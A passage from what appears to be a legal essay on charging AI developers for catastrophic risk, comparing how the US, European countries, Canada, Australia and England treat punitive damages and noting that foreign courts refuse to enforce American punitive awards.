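Most other countries would have to charge for catastrophic risk in another way, and a regulator's fine, compulsory insurance or a fee before release would be more natural. According to the survey in *Exxon*, France, Germany, Austria and Switzerland have no punitive damages, and Canadian and Australian courts award them only rarely. England allows them in a few situations, including when a defendant expected its profit to exceed the compensation it would owe. This exception might cover a developer that knowingly chose to pay for accidents instead of preventing them, but English courts rarely go above three times compensation. Courts in Germany, Italy and Japan have refused to enforce American punitive judgments, so a developer with most of its assets abroad might never pay an award that an American court had upheld.
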